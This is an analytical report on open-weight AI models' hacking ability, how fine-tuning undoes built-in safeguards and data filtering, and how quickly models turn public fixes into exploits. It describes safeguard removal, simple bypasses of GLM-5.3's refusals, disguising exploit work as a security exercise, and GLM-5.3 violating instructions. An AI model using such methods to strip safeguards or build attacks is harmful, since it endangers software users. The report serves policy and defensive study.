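The choice of tests explains much of the variation. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 42% and 80%. The science questions are too easy to separate the best models, and developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. Z.AI said that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written.

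Irregular found a related problem when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had memorised the original code, which contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. A model that finds flaws by comparing code with a memorised copy might not find them in software it has never seen. Closed models do this too, so it is unclear how much memorisation distorts the measured lag.

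CAISI and Epoch AI disagree about whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking or in general. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general. Epoch AI put the average overall lag at four months in May 2026, shorter than its later estimate for hacking. In October 2025 it had estimated the overall lag at about three months, so by that measure the lag had not shrunk.

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. Lyptus Research measures models' hacking ability by how long a human would need to do the tasks they can complete. According to The Decoder, Lyptus found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models are about 5.7 months behind, so an open model would manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model could. If the length doubled only every 9.8 months, Lyptus's figure for the whole period since 2019, an open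 model eight months behind would manage tasks 57% as long, a smaller difference in ability despite the longer lag.

Some of the testers also have something to gain. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and restricts its own best hacking models, so evidence that a rival has given the same ability away supports its policy. Semgrep sells a code-scanning tool. Moonshot reports on Kimi, its product site, that K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a coding test by 65.7% to 58.2%, which would suggest no lag. AISI and CAISI don't sell models, although CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI. Their results deserve the most weight, and five months is a reasonable working estimate of the lag for hacking. Defenders who need to be cautious should plan for four months.

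### What sets the lag

The developers of the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese and have less computing power than their American rivals, partly because of American chip controls. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data that a competitive model needs. A shortage of chips can explain why these developers are behind, but not why they are only months behind.

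One explanation is that developers can improve an existing model quickly. They spend the most on the first stage of training, which produces a base model, and then improve it with post-training, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 14 weeks after Kimi K3 and is the same model with substantially more post-training. GLM-5.3 came out less than two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI used the same base model for both and attributed all the improvement to post-training.

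Post-training can also target a particular ability. Z.AI had GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to build exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The lag for a dangerous ability therefore depends partly on whether a developer decides to train for it. It could nearly disappear in one field while staying at six months in the others.

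Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. They need only customer access to the better model, not its weights. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported suspicions that GLM-5.2 had been distilled from rivals' models. Distillation would help explain a short lag, because a developer can start copying a closed model as soon as it goes on sale.

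But it may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so Z.AI probably had little chance to collect its answers, yet GLM-5.3 came close to it at building exploits. Z.AI could have learned from other closed models instead, but two of them, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored only 38% and 41% on ExploitBench, compared with Mythos Preview's 57%. However, stronger models were publicly available, with safeguards on, by late July.

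Published training methods also help other developers avoid repeating failed experiments. Even an announcement with no technical detail is useful, because competitors learn from it that an ability is within reach and worth paying for. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it warned defenders but also showed every other developer what to aim for.

Deliberate delay has so far added very little to the lag. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Moonshot promised to release K3.1 Pro's weights within 12 days of the model's launch. A developer could wait much longer, or stop publishing the weights of its best models. The lag would then lengthen sharply if no other developer had an open-weight model nearly as good.

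### Which models run on a personal machine

People often describe these models as "locally runnable", which can mean they run on anything from a phone to a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. SecureWorld's *Alert* told security staff that anyone could run GLM-5.2 on consumer-grade hardware. CAISI used cloud servers with NVIDIA's H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips. The hobbyist who ran a compressed copy at home showed that consumer hardware can work, but the machine was too slow for most long attacks.

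GLM-5.3 may be easier to run. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in The Batch, gives its size as 320 billion parameters. That figure is hard to reconcile with the account that it shares a base model with GLM-5.2, because earlier GLM-5 models reportedly have 744 billion parameters. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 160 gigabytes if the smaller figure is right and 372 if the larger one is. Both are far too large for a gaming graphics card, but a very well-equipped home computer could hold either in ordinary memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as many as Kimi K3, would need about 1,400 gigabytes.

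In the Lawfare article that called restrictions unwinnable, Uren said governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The first downloadable model at about that level now exists, but it needs a data-centre server.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. The largest open-weight models were then about three months behind the best, so small models took up to nine months longer to catch up. If the same holds for hacking, a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 could run on a consumer graphics card by June 2027.

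That date could be too early or too late. Epoch AI's finding concerned general ability, and small models may take longer to learn attacks that require hours of planning. But a light version of GLM-5.3 called Flash has already built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 in usage fees, according to an AI-written summary of Anthropic's findings published on the French news site Le Fil IA (2026). Flash may be too large to run on a gaming graphics card, but its success suggests that building exploits doesn't always require the biggest model.

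Slow hardware also limits what a model can do in practice. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take a human about 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens to use, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. A home machine that produces half a million tokens a day would need 20 days to write ten million, although the model would spend part of an attack reading, which is faster than writing.

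## Whether safeguards can be built into the weights

When someone runs a model on their own machine, the only safeguards that apply are those in the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can easily undo the training that teaches a model to refuse. Researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, or to make models hard to retrain. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked best so far. But it works much better for specialised biology than for hacking, and someone who has the right text can reverse it with little effort.

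### Changing a finished model

Developers would find it most convenient to add a safeguard after training a model. One way is unlearning, which tries to remove what the model knows about one subject. A common method, RMU, adjusts the weights until text on that subject produces something like random noise inside the model, while other text produces much the same activity as before. The model then does badly on questions about the subject.

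Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmful text has consistently undone the best unlearning methods within just dozens of steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of text. The likely reason is that unlearning blocks the model's use of the harmful knowledge without erasing it.

Some researchers repeatedly simulate harmful fine-tuning during training and adjust the model so that the fine-tuning achieves less. They often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of model, the most resistant one withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The more resistant models also tended to lose general knowledge and fluency.

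One reason for the difference is that each method trains the model against a narrow range of attacks, and a real attacker can choose one outside that range. Researchers who invent a method also choose the tests for it. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in this field and offers a common set of nine attacks, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models.

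### The Deep Ignorance experiment

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing dangerous material from that stage. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with all the data and some with a filtered version.

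The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist words. The strict version removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version, which the researchers used for a shorter final stage, passed the flagged documents to a small language model that restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

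The researchers tested the models on questions about related but harmless biology, not on whether they could help make a weapon. They had to discard many of the questions because a model could guess the answers. Always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46%. In a harder version, where the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

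They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of specialist text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid those added safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. Companies could therefore adapt a filtered model to their own work without weakening the safeguard.

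However, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more, but they think the text would be harder to get than the computing power. The dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

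Someone who can collect the text needed to restore knowledge filtered from a model's training data probably understands the subject already and needs the model least. Filtering should therefore hold back novices most, and they are the people AI might otherwise help most. But one capable person could restore the missing knowledge and publish the resulting model for everyone else, just as people already publish models with their safety training removed.

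### What the 2026 experiments added

Several groups have since tried to improve on this result, mostly using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data and kept the rest of each document. A news story about a war, for example, could lose only its sentence on a disease. At 1.8 billion parameters, their model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one thirtieth. Ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell slightly.

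The figure of 7,000 describes how much knowledge is missing, not how hard it is to restore. Restoring the model took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU. Restoring a model trained with whole documents removed took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The two teams used different models, measures and unlearning methods, so the size of the advantage is still uncertain.

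In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the removed documents during pretraining. Every 50 steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of these documents. They compared this with other methods on models with about a billion parameters. In the table, loss measures how badly a model predicts text or answers, so an increase means lost ability. All changes are relative to an unfiltered model.

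| Method | Medical text needed to undo it | Change in loss on general text | Change in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 tokens | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 150,000 tokens | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Filtering tokens | 230,000 tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2,090,000 tokens | +0.01 | +0.59 |

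Suppression made the model about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone, and it did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than the other two additions. The advantage grew with model size, from three times in the smallest models. But filtering alone can be undone by fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, so suppression only raises the amount of text needed to about twenty novels. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning for longer, the suppressed model ended up no worse at medical questions than one with filtered tokens.

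Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting them but hardly affected predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost ability and cost less than $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Most of these sequences are public, so the cost of collecting them offers little protection. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

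Larger models might be harder to restore. In the protein experiment, the cost rose roughly in line with size between the two largest models. If that continued, a model 100 times larger than the biggest would cost up to about $8,000 to restore. This very rough estimate suggests that size alone won't stop a well-funded group. Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger than the largest models in any of these experiments, and nobody has published a comparable test on a model that size.

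### Why hacking is harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. A model is unlikely to work out an obscure fact about a virus from the documents that remain. Filtering has not reliably prevented general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in the data.

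Hacking depends on some precise facts but mostly on general skill. A vulnerability is usually an ordinary programming mistake, and a model that can find and fix mistakes in a program has learned much of what it needs to exploit them. A developer could remove every article about hacking from the training data and still leave the programming manuals, source code and bug reports that teach this skill. Removing those too would ruin the model for the programmers who make up much of its market. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an unsolved problem for filtering.

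Models can also learn to hack by practising in post-training, as GLM-5.3 did, without reading about it. KIberblick reports that the model's documentation describes the resulting ability as "emergent" and as having developed faster than expected. Filtering pretraining text does not prevent such practice.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest thing to a real test of filtering hacking data out of training. Moonshot removed such data, yet the model matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Nobody can tell how much difference the filtering made without an otherwise identical model trained on all the data. But the model could still hack, so its release couldn't be considered safe on the grounds that it lacked that ability.

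Topics in biology are also hard to separate. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering whole fields of science out of training data has produced more durable results than filtering out niche topics, perhaps because models can learn much of the same thing from related material. Tse and colleagues add that researchers still don't know which training content leads to which abilities.

### Giving the model what it lacks

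Filtering harmful text out of a model's training data doesn't stop the model from using such text when it appears in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about specialist biology papers and gave the models each paper's abstract along with the question. The filtered models did well. Models with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, did badly even though the abstracts contained the answers. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstracts, all of the safeguards failed.

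This is a serious weakness because people routinely connect models to search engines and document collections. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if dangerous information is easy to find, since a person could search for it directly. Their reply is only partly convincing, because a model may be much better than a novice at finding and combining information from many sources.

However, the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, and answering them takes much less understanding than using several papers to solve a practical problem in a laboratory. Novices search a subject less well than experts do, and a model with no background in the subject may have the same disadvantage. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this in large models. Until there is one, filtering looks useful mainly for material that is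 hard to find by searching.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can also try to find out before release how dangerous its model would be if misused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI for gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained one version to comply with harmful requests and others to be as capable as possible at threat-related biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker who had considerable expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

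The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 at hacking and on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the modified model did not reach High, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

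OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so its comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. But the test could measure only what was possible with the methods of 2025, and people can go on improving a released model for years with better training methods and tools.

The study also suggests that filtering may do little if it removes only some of the hazardous material, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of it. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a similar model whose biology data had not been halved. If 100 documents explain the same fact and 50 are removed, a model can still learn it from the 50 that remain.

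### Z.AI's two-week delay

Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the company said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, while letting selected security partners use the model.

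Z.AI publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, which has worked with Z.AI on risk management, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had done so. According to the article, Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

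Of these, only the refusal training stays with the downloaded weights, and it is the least durable kind of safeguard. Two weeks was enough time to add more refusal training, but far too little to pretrain the model again on filtered data. The developer has to decide on filtering before training starts, when it may not yet know how dangerous the model will be.

In outside tests soon afterwards, Anthropic usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques. Pogorelec reports that Irregular separately found that the model violated instructions, which should also concern defenders who use it. According to Axios, Z.AI had acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release. The licence adds little protection because, according to ifeng's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026), it requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10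 billion that want to offer the model as a service.

The two-week delay gave Z.AI's partners a short head start. The company said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But maintainers can't have fixed many in two weeks, given how slowly they patched the flaws that Anthropic reported.

A developer could use a longer staged release to watch how people use a model before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss ways to give users some of the benefits of open weights in the meantime. In a split deployment, users run most of the model themselves while the developer keeps the rest on its servers. This slows the model down, and attackers can already reconstruct small hidden portions of small models. A developer could also tie a model to secure hardware, which few users have, or encrypt it so that it runs without revealing its weights.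 Current encryption methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, far too few for a leading model.

These release methods are one of five areas in their research agenda, which lists 16 open problems. The other areas are choosing training data, resisting modification, testing modified models, and tracing where models go after release. Progress in any of these areas would help only if developers adopted the results, and adoption has been poor. Gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model that Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

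### Only the models whose makers take part

An attacker can choose the least protected model. Suppose nine of ten developers filter dangerous biology out of their training data, and the tenth doesn't but is three months behind. An attacker who needs that knowledge has to wait three months at most. If the tenth developer is two years behind, the other nine have given defenders two years, which is well worth the small burden of filtering. Unfiltered models that are already public will stay available, so filtering can withhold only abilities that no downloadable model has yet.

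## Whether software can be fixed before it is attacked

Developers can't easily leave hacking skill out of a model, so defenders mostly have to fix the software flaws a model could exploit. Project Glasswing found flaws far faster than maintainers could fix them, because people still have to do much of the work between finding a flaw and installing the fix.

### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability usually begins as a programming mistake that nobody notices, sometimes for decades. If an attacker finds it first, the software's maker has had no time to prepare, and security staff call the flaw a zero-day. A researcher who finds it first normally tells the maker privately and allows up to 90 days for a fix before publishing the details. The maker checks the report, writes and tests a fix, and releases a new version, which users have to install.

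A published fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Security staff call a flaw an N-day when it is public but still unpatched on some machines. Open-source developers often publish corrected code days or weeks before they release the version that contains it. The patch gap for their users therefore includes both the wait for the release and the time before they install it.

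| Step | What AI speeds up | What still waits on people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | The search, for both sides | Very little |
| Checking the report | Reproducing the flaw | Deciding how serious it is and who should fix it |
| Writing the fix | A first draft | Review by someone who knows the program |
| Building an attack from the fix | Reading the change and writing the exploit | Choosing targets and reaching them |
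| Releasing the fix | Some of the testing | Approval and scheduling |
| Installing the fix | Little so far | Testing on local systems, agreeing on downtime, restarting |

Checking reports used to be the worst bottleneck. Willison describes how anyone could easily prompt a model to find a "problem" in a program, while the maintainers had to spend hours on each plausible report. Mozilla found that this changed within a few months, because the models improved and its engineers got much better at directing them.

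The 90-day custom is also becoming harder to justify. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security expert Himanshu Anand thinks the custom rests on assumptions that no longer hold. One is that whoever finds a bug is probably the only person who has found it. If several people run similar models on the same program, that assumption is probably wrong, and keeping the bug secret for 90 days may protect nobody.

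### Epoch AI's attacks on six versions of Firefox

Mozilla tries to avoid drawing attention to its security fixes. According to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026), it restricts access to security reports until most users have updated. It describes the fixes in the public code as ordinary improvements, but anyone can read that code.

At the end of October 2026, Epoch AI published an experiment on whether GLM-5.3 could exploit software flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) say they wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and only the information that was public when that version came out. They told it to look for such fixes, then left it to work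 alone for up to 48 hours. It had to recognise which changes concerned security and decide which flaws to use.

GLM-5.3 got its file-stealing web page to work on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A visitor only had to load the page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and a successful attack cost about $1,000 per version. A criminal could use the same access to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

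The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. That is about $17,000 for each of the six versions, which is closer to what a first attacker might pay. Someone who already had a working setup could have attacked each new version for about $6,000 in all, and would have had a working attack for most of those six weeks. A criminal group could easily afford $6,000, though it is a lot to spend on a prank.

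To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 needed a second, unpublished flaw in addition to reading the fixes, because the browser's other protections still kept it away from the files. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model found this flaw again in every attempt. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

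A faster release would not have fixed this second flaw, because Mozilla didn't know about it, so the result is less clearly about the patch gap. The flaw is also some evidence against the view that defenders with the best models will find flaws first. Mozilla had been searching Firefox with frontier models since the spring, yet an open-weight model repeatedly found a flaw that was still unpatched.

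The team spent about another $100,000 trying the same approach on Chrome, but it failed. Ament and colleagues don't treat the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. The team had described the work as a security exercise, as a criminal also could, and none of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 blocked it.

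### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Anthropic had run a larger set of tests in June to see how fast its own models, with their safeguards off, could turn a fix into an attack (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). The researchers tested the models on 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview reproduced 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for eight. Opus 4.8 built two exploits, and the other models built one or none.

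Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla released the version containing the fix 18 days later. The median wait between publishing a fix and releasing it was 19 days across the 18 fixes, which Xiao and colleagues call fast by industry standards.

They also tested 21 fixes to the core of Windows, where attackers can't read the source code and must work from the finished program. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws and turned eight into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Each attack cost about $2,000. The slowest took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Microsoft's automatic update service takes about seven days to offer a fix to 90% of the devices in a fleet, and forces a restart only on day 11. Keeping source code secret therefore gives much less protection than it used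 to, at least against the best closed models. Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

Anthropic's tests were easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers gave the model the relevant change, and they tested one component of Firefox instead of the whole browser. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has access to the machine. The first two limitations don't apply to the later experiment, which used the complete browser and required GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, to find the change itself.

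Neither experiment required the model to succeed with every fix, and an attacker needs to succeed with only one, so large batches of fixes give attackers more to choose from. Microsoft set a new record for the size of its monthly update three times in a row, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

### The exposure window

How long people are exposed after a fix becomes public depends on two delays:

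exposure = time until users install the fix − time to build an attack from it.

Users are not exposed if they install the fix before the attack is built. If they install it seven days after publication and the attack takes two days to build, they are exposed for five days. In the table, those seven days are made up of four days waiting for the release and three waiting for installation.

| Change | Fix installed after | Attack ready after | Days exposed |
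|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 2 days | 5 |
| Attackers need only 12 hours | 7 days | 12 hours | 6.5 |
| Users install one day after release | 5 days | 2 days | 3 |
| Developer releases one day after publication | 4 days | 2 days | 2 |
| Developer keeps the fix private until release | 3 days | 2 days | 1 |
| Fix kept private, and users install within a day | 1 day | 2 days | 0 |

Faster models can't make this example much worse. Even if building an attack took no time, users would be exposed for seven days instead of five. Defenders can shorten the exposure by much more, and the largest single gain comes from keeping the fix private until it is ready to install. That is harder for open-source projects, whose volunteers usually review each other's work in public. KIberblick mentions an OCaml maintainer who proposed a security fix that somebody scanned within ten minutes.

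Firefox and Chrome have already shortened the wait for fixes by moving to weekly updates. If users install each update at once, a seven-day wait leaves them exposed for five days to an attack that is ready in two, compared with 17 days under the 19-day wait in Anthropic's study. Epoch AI's attacks succeeded against the weekly schedule, but an attacker would have had less time to use each one.

The formula covers only attacks built from a published fix. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average time between a fix and the first attack as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means attacks began, on average, before the fix existed, so even installing it instantly would have been too late for many victims. Most of that fall happened before models could build sophisticated exploits on their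 own, so AI can't be the main reason.

These averages include only flaws that attackers used, which are a small minority. The same is true of the figures in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began using in the third quarter of 2026, on average three days after disclosure. Attackers could exploit 34 of them without a password or any action by the victim. An organisation that could predict which flaws attackers would use could delay fixing most of the others.

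### How quickly organisations install fixes

Most organisations patch their software far more slowly than browsers are patched. Verizon's annual study of data breaches looked at flaws that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists as known to be exploited. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the median time to fix one fully was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. The organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38%. In 31% of the breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier.

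Moody's, the credit-rating company, reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use and 107 days for others. Its data comes from a different company and is counted from public disclosure, so the two medians aren't directly comparable. The next table applies the exposure formula to both. The 59-day column uses the time between Microsoft's fix and the WannaCry attack of 2017.

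| Time to install the fix | Exposed if the attack takes 59 days | If it takes 2 days | If it takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days (example above) | 0 days | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 43 days (Verizon's median) | 0 days | 41 days | 42.5 days |
| 87 days (Moody's median) | 28 days | 85 days | 86.5 days |

An organisation that takes 43 days to fix its software used to be safe, because an attack took 59 days to build. Now that an attack can take two days, the same organisation is exposed for 41 of the 43 days. Building the attack even faster could add only two more days of exposure. Attackers who use GLM-5.3 may already be able to build attacks in two days for some software.

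The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of flaws on individual machines. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, written for Qualys by Abbasi (2026), reports that 35% of the listed flaws were still open after 28 days and that 9% had no prospect of a fix soon. CISO Platform says that even in strong programmes 60% to 70% remain open after a week. The cause seems to be the volume of flaws rather than a lack of effort. Organisations closed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number to close had grown nearly eightfold in four years, to 527 million. The number still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million, although it fell as a share of the total from about 45% to 35%.

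Qualys sells tools that speed up this work, and some of the growth may reflect better scanning. But the records cover 2025, before Mythos Preview, so the later increase in discoveries added to an existing backlog. Moody's data, from February 2026, also predates most of that increase.

Organisations patch slowly because they test fixes to avoid crashes, and because many fixes require taking a system offline. Abbasi quotes Verizon's suggestion that the data shows a "speed of light", or maximum speed, for any process that depends on human review, scheduled maintenance and approval. That seems too strong, since organisations patch much faster in an emergency and browsers already update without any of these steps. However, a hospital that patched its scanners as fast as its browsers would have to accept some risk of breaking them.

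In June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let lower-risk ones wait. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of the order's risk criteria, and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Agencies had until early December to start meeting the deadlines. If attackers took two days to exploit a flaw, an agency that fixed it in three would be exposed for one day rather than 41. But the order doesn't bind companies or hospitals, and nobody can meet a three-day deadline for a flaw that has no fix.

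### Whether defenders eventually run out of flaws to find

Some defenders believe that a program contains a limited number of flaws and that AI can now find nearly all of them. After the first trial of Mythos Preview, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to TechSpot, Holley reasons that automated tools now seem to cover every kind of bug that leads to a vulnerability. On this view, once defenders can search their own code cheaply, they gain the advantage even if attackers later get the same tools.

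Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of both sides searching harder supports this in the long run. But attackers can find a lot on the way. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and defenders search nine times as fast as attackers. If the two sides start together and search independently, the chance that attackers find a particular flaw first is

1/(1 + 9) = 10%.

Attackers therefore find about 100 of the 1,000 first. To cut that to ten, defenders would have to search 99 times as fast.

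How long attackers can use those 100 flaws depends on how fast each side finds them. If defenders take 100 days on average to find any given flaw and attackers take 900, the number of flaws known only to attackers peaks at 39 after about three months, then falls to about nine after a year and probably none after two. If both sides become twice as fast, attackers still find 100 first, but these times halve. In this example, Holley's conclusion holds only after about a year in which attackers have flaws they can use.

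A head start helps defenders considerably. If they search alone until they have found 700 of the 1,000 flaws, attackers will be first to only about 30 of the remaining 300. Glasswing gave its members roughly this kind of head start.

Firefox still had undiscovered flaws in the autumn. *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a single round of updates at the end of September. In November, a newer model found 81 more flaws in Firefox, according to *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (EconoTimes, 2026). Some of these may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April. Counts have also risen because Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each memory bug it finds internally, instead of grouping them. But a better model probably also finds flaws that an older one missed. If so, each new generation of models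 gives attackers and defenders a new set of flaws to find, and defenders need early access to each generation.

### New code, old devices and abandoned software

Real programs keep changing. Suppose developers add one new flaw a day to the program in the example, and the two sides search at their original speeds. About once every ten days, attackers find a new flaw before defenders do, and defenders take another 100 days to find it. Attackers therefore have about ten flaws that defenders don't know about, and this number never falls to zero. If both sides search twice as fast, the number drops to five.

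Slow installation exposes even more flaws. Defenders in this example eventually publish one fix a day. If attackers need two days to turn a fix into an attack and an organisation takes 43 days to install it, the organisation will have about 41 published flaws open to attack at any time. That is four times the attackers' private supply, and finding flaws faster doesn't reduce it. Most attackers wouldn't build an attack for every fix, but they can choose the most useful ones. Installing fixes twice as fast would help such an organisation more than any improvement in finding flaws.

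When many old flaws are found at once, people who update automatically benefit, but organisations that are slow to install fixes may be worse off for a time. Attackers didn't know about most of the flaws before either. Once a fix is released, they can study it to learn how to break into machines that haven't installed it.

Old and abandoned products are the extreme case, because nobody will ever install a fix. According to Xiao and colleagues, N-days have historically done the most harm to industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances. Many of these can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods or with the manufacturer's permission. KIberblick says Epoch AI is particularly worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* says espionage groups already deliberately target routers and the devices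 that let staff connect from outside, which usually lack software for detecting intruders.

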